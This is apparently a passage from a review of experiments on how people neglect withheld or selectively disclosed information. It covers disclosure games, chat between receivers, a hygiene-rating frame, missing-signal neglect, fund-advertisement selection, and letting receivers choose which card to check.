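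An earlier version of the experiment suggests that buyers can also become more careful. In the dissertation *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams* (Zhang, 2018), some sellers could buy more evidence without buyers knowing whether they had. This let sellers be more selective about what they showed, but buyers lowered their bids by more than enough to offset it, so on average they overbid less than in the versions without this option. Buyers may have found it easier to imagine hidden evidence when the rules drew attention to how sellers could get more of it.

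Sheth attributes the different results for buyers' welfare to the difficulty of the task. In the number game, a disclosed number leaves nothing to work out, so more disclosure reduces mistakes. In the other experiment, a buyer who sees six favorable pieces of evidence instead of four still has to work out what the seller left out. In both experiments, competition increased disclosure but didn't make receivers more skeptical.

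### Talking it over

Receivers might see through silence if they could discuss it with someone. Montero and Sheth tested this in *Naivety about hidden information*, using a version of the number game in which each sender faced two receivers. The 303 participants played 30 rounds without feedback. In the consultation version, the two receivers could chat on their computers for up to a minute before each made a separate guess.

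In another version, the researchers described the game as a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating, and showed participants a card resembling the official British sticker. They thought this might make it clearer why a good restaurant would disclose.

| | Standard game | Receivers could chat | Hygiene ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 102 | 99 |
| Numbers disclosed | 51% | 53% | 53% |
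| Average number behind a blank | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Average guess on a blank | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| Share of the warranted discount | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The disclosure rates and shares are calculated from the published figures. Neither change significantly affected disclosure or receivers' guesses. Montero and Sheth also paid receivers to report their beliefs about hidden numbers accurately, and those beliefs didn't change significantly either. With the same amount of disclosure and the same errors, receivers had no obvious way to earn more.

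Talking may have helped so little because receivers rarely discussed why the sender was silent. They did seem to find silence puzzling, since they talked in 53 percent of cases when the sender hid the number and 35 percent when the sender disclosed it. But of 2,302 messages, 611 were about what to guess and only 70 gave a reason for the sender's silence, such as "He didn't reveal it, probably means its low". Many of the rest were greetings and small talk.

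Pairs who had sent more messages about reasons guessed somewhat lower, but this result was only marginally significant. The messages may not have caused the lower guesses, because people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to write them.

Montero and Sheth point out that discussion works best when people can recognize a correct answer as soon as they hear it. A receiver whose partner says that silence means a low number can't check this, because the game provides no feedback. The partner also may not know whether "low" means 1 or 2.5.

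The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Receivers in each version of the game came from only six sessions, and the margin of error for the effect of chatting runs from a drop of about 0.2 in the average guess to a rise of about 0.1. Receivers in the standard game guessed 0.3 too high, so chatting might have removed up to two thirds of the error. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, adjusted for the computer having drawn slightly too many low numbers. Receivers' error was then no longer statistically significant in the chat version, though it still was in the other two versions of the game. But that difference may be due to chance, and the direct comparison found no effect.

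### A familiar setting

The hygiene frame lowered the guess that senders expected from receivers when the owner displayed no rating, from 2.29 in the standard game to 1.89. Receivers actually guessed 2.19, so they were less suspicious than senders expected. Even though senders expected more suspicion under the hygiene frame, they didn't disclose significantly more often.

The frame made the game's story familiar but left out doubts people have about real restaurants. In a 2019 Food Standards Agency survey cited by Montero and Sheth, 62 percent of people associated a missing sticker with poor hygiene. Others thought the business had not been inspected (17 percent) or had not got round to putting up the sticker (9 percent). In the experiment, everyone knew that the owner had a rating and had decided not to display it. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether diners would become more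 skeptical if they learned that a restaurant with no sticker had already been inspected.

It does make one criticism of the number game less convincing. If receivers were too trusting only because secret numbers are abstract, a story about restaurants should have made them less trusting. But the estimated effect of the frame is imprecise, and its margin of error includes a drop of 0.3 in the average guess, which would remove most of the receivers' error.

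### Reminders of what is missing

Some people may fail to account for missing information because they never think about it. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke asked people to estimate an unknown quantity but showed them only some of the relevant signals. They knew the rule for choosing which signals they saw, which favored those that agreed with their first impression. Nobody was trying to mislead them, so they didn't need to think about a sender's motives.

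Suppose there are six signals (50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150) and a person sees only the three above 100, which average 130. Someone who knows that three more signals exist, all below 100, can assume they average about 70. The best estimate of the average of all six is then 100.

Many of Enke's participants averaged only the signals in front of them. Further tests suggested that, for many, the missing signals did not come to mind at all. Fewer people made the mistake when Enke simplified the calculations or drew their attention to the signals they had not seen. The missing signals were just as hidden in the easier task, so people who are busy with arithmetic may have less attention left for asking whether they have all the data.

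Reminders would probably help less in the number game, where receivers almost certainly notice the blank. They still have to work out what the blank implies, and even a table of how often senders had hidden each number did not help.

Consumer psychologists Frank Kardes and his co-authors studied a similar mistake they call omission neglect, in which people form strong opinions of a product without noticing that its description leaves out something important. *Debiasing Omission Neglect* (2006) reported that people judged an incompletely described product more moderately if they had first thought about which criteria mattered to them. Someone who has decided that battery life matters is more likely to notice that a camera's description doesn't mention it.

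However, people can moderate their opinion without becoming skeptical. Suppose cameras rate 5 out of 10 on average, and a description that mentions only good features makes people expect an 8. Those who notice that it omits battery life may lower their estimate to 6 because they are less certain. But if the maker left out battery life because it was terrible, the right estimate might be 3. To reach that estimate, people also have to ask why the maker left it out.

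### Telling investors that a company picked its best funds

Even a mutual fund company with no skill will usually have a successful fund to advertise. If each fund has an even chance of beating the market in any year, it has a 1 in 32 chance of doing so five years in a row. A company with 30 such funds has a 61 percent chance of having at least one with a five-year streak (1 − (31/32)^30).

In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (2009), Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer found that the funds companies advertised had typically done much better than the companies' other funds. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as if the company had not picked them, unless the advertisement contained an obvious cue that it had.

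General experience in a field may not be enough to make people skeptical. The professionals presumably knew that companies have several funds and prefer to advertise good ones, but they did not use this knowledge until something reminded them. The bidders in blind auctions did become skeptical, after repeatedly buying hidden objects and seeing what they were worth.

A cue helped both groups, which is encouraging because a regulator could require one. For example, it could require an advertisement to state how many funds the company runs and how the advertised fund ranks among them. But investors in an experiment read an advertisement because a researcher asks them to. Outside an experiment, investors may pay less attention to the same words at the bottom of a page, and a company has no reason to make the warning easy to notice.

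### Letting the receiver choose what to check

Letting receivers pick the evidence is an alternative to making them more skeptical of what a sender picks. Burdea and colleagues tested this with 192 students in Nottingham. The sender saw two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and made a claim about both, which could be false. The receiver then saw one of the cards, which the sender chose in half of the sessions and the receiver chose in the other half. The receiver earned 50 pence for accepting the hand if the cards added up to at least 11, or for rejecting it if they added up to less. The sender earned 50 pence whenever the receiver accepted. They played 30 rounds and saw both cards after each one.

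When senders could choose, they showed the higher card 96 percent of the time. A skeptical receiver should therefore assume that the hidden card is no higher than the visible one. The table shows the chance that a hand is good, ignoring what the sender claims about the hidden card.

| Card shown | If the sender had picked it at random | If it is the higher card |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0% |
| 6 | 56% | 27% |
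| 7 | 67% | 54% |
| 8 | 78% | 73% |

The two calculations lead to different decisions only for a 6. A receiver who treats the card as random should accept, while one who allows for the sender's choice should reject. When the sender showed a 6 and claimed to have a good hand, receivers accepted more than 40 percent of the time. Burdea and colleagues calculate from the senders' actual behavior that accepting every card of 7 or more would have led to the right decision 81 percent of the time, and that accepting every 6 as well would have lowered this to 75 percent.

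Receivers who could choose a card avoided this problem but didn't make full use of the choice. They checked the card with the higher claim only 65 percent of the time, though it was usually the better one to check, and none did so every time.

| | Sender chose the card | Receiver chose the card |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver decided correctly | 77% | 78% |
| Best possible with the available information | 83% | 85% |
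| Bad hands accepted, with a card of 7 or more | 68% | 44% |
| Bad hands accepted, without such a card | 14% | 23% |

When receivers chose which card to check, they accepted fewer bad hands with one high card but more bad hands with no high card, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Simple rules would have helped them more than this choice did. For receivers who could choose, the rule was to check the card with the higher claimed value, and to accept only if that claim was true, the card was at least a 7 and the sender claimed a good hand. This rule would have led to the right decision 85 percent of the time.

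Receivers accepted or rejected hands instead of estimating their value, so the experiment can't show directly whether choosing which card to see changed their beliefs. They were more willing to accept a hand after seeing a middling card if they had chosen the card themselves. That was partly justified, because a 5 they had chosen might well be the lower of the two cards, while a 5 chosen by the sender almost certainly was not.

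### Which changes worked

| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Receivers' judgments improved | Feedback in the number game, easier calculations, reminders about missing information, obvious cues of selection |
| Receivers did better, but their estimates did not improve | Two senders competing to be chosen |
| Neither improved reliably | Discussion between receivers, a realistic setting, switching roles, higher stakes |

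Two results don't fit neatly with the rest. In the experiment by Penczynski and colleagues, competition made buyers' judgments worse. Letting receivers choose which card to check didn't change their earnings, but nobody measured their beliefs.

The changes in the top row drew people's attention to hidden information, made it easier to use, or let them learn afterward what it was. With discussion or a realistic setting, people had to work this out for themselves. This pattern is only suggestive, because the successful reminders come from tasks in which people could overlook the missing information, while the failures come mostly from the number game, in which they could not.

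The evidence for most individual changes is also limited. Sheth's comparison and the experiment by Montero and Sheth each had six groups of participants per version, so only fairly large effects on guesses would have been clear. Penczynski and colleagues report replicating their result on competition, but Sheth used a different game and found no significant change in guesses. This section covers only one test each of discussion and the hygiene frame. A useful next experiment would add a reminder to the number game by asking receivers, before each guess, which numbers a sender would want to hide.
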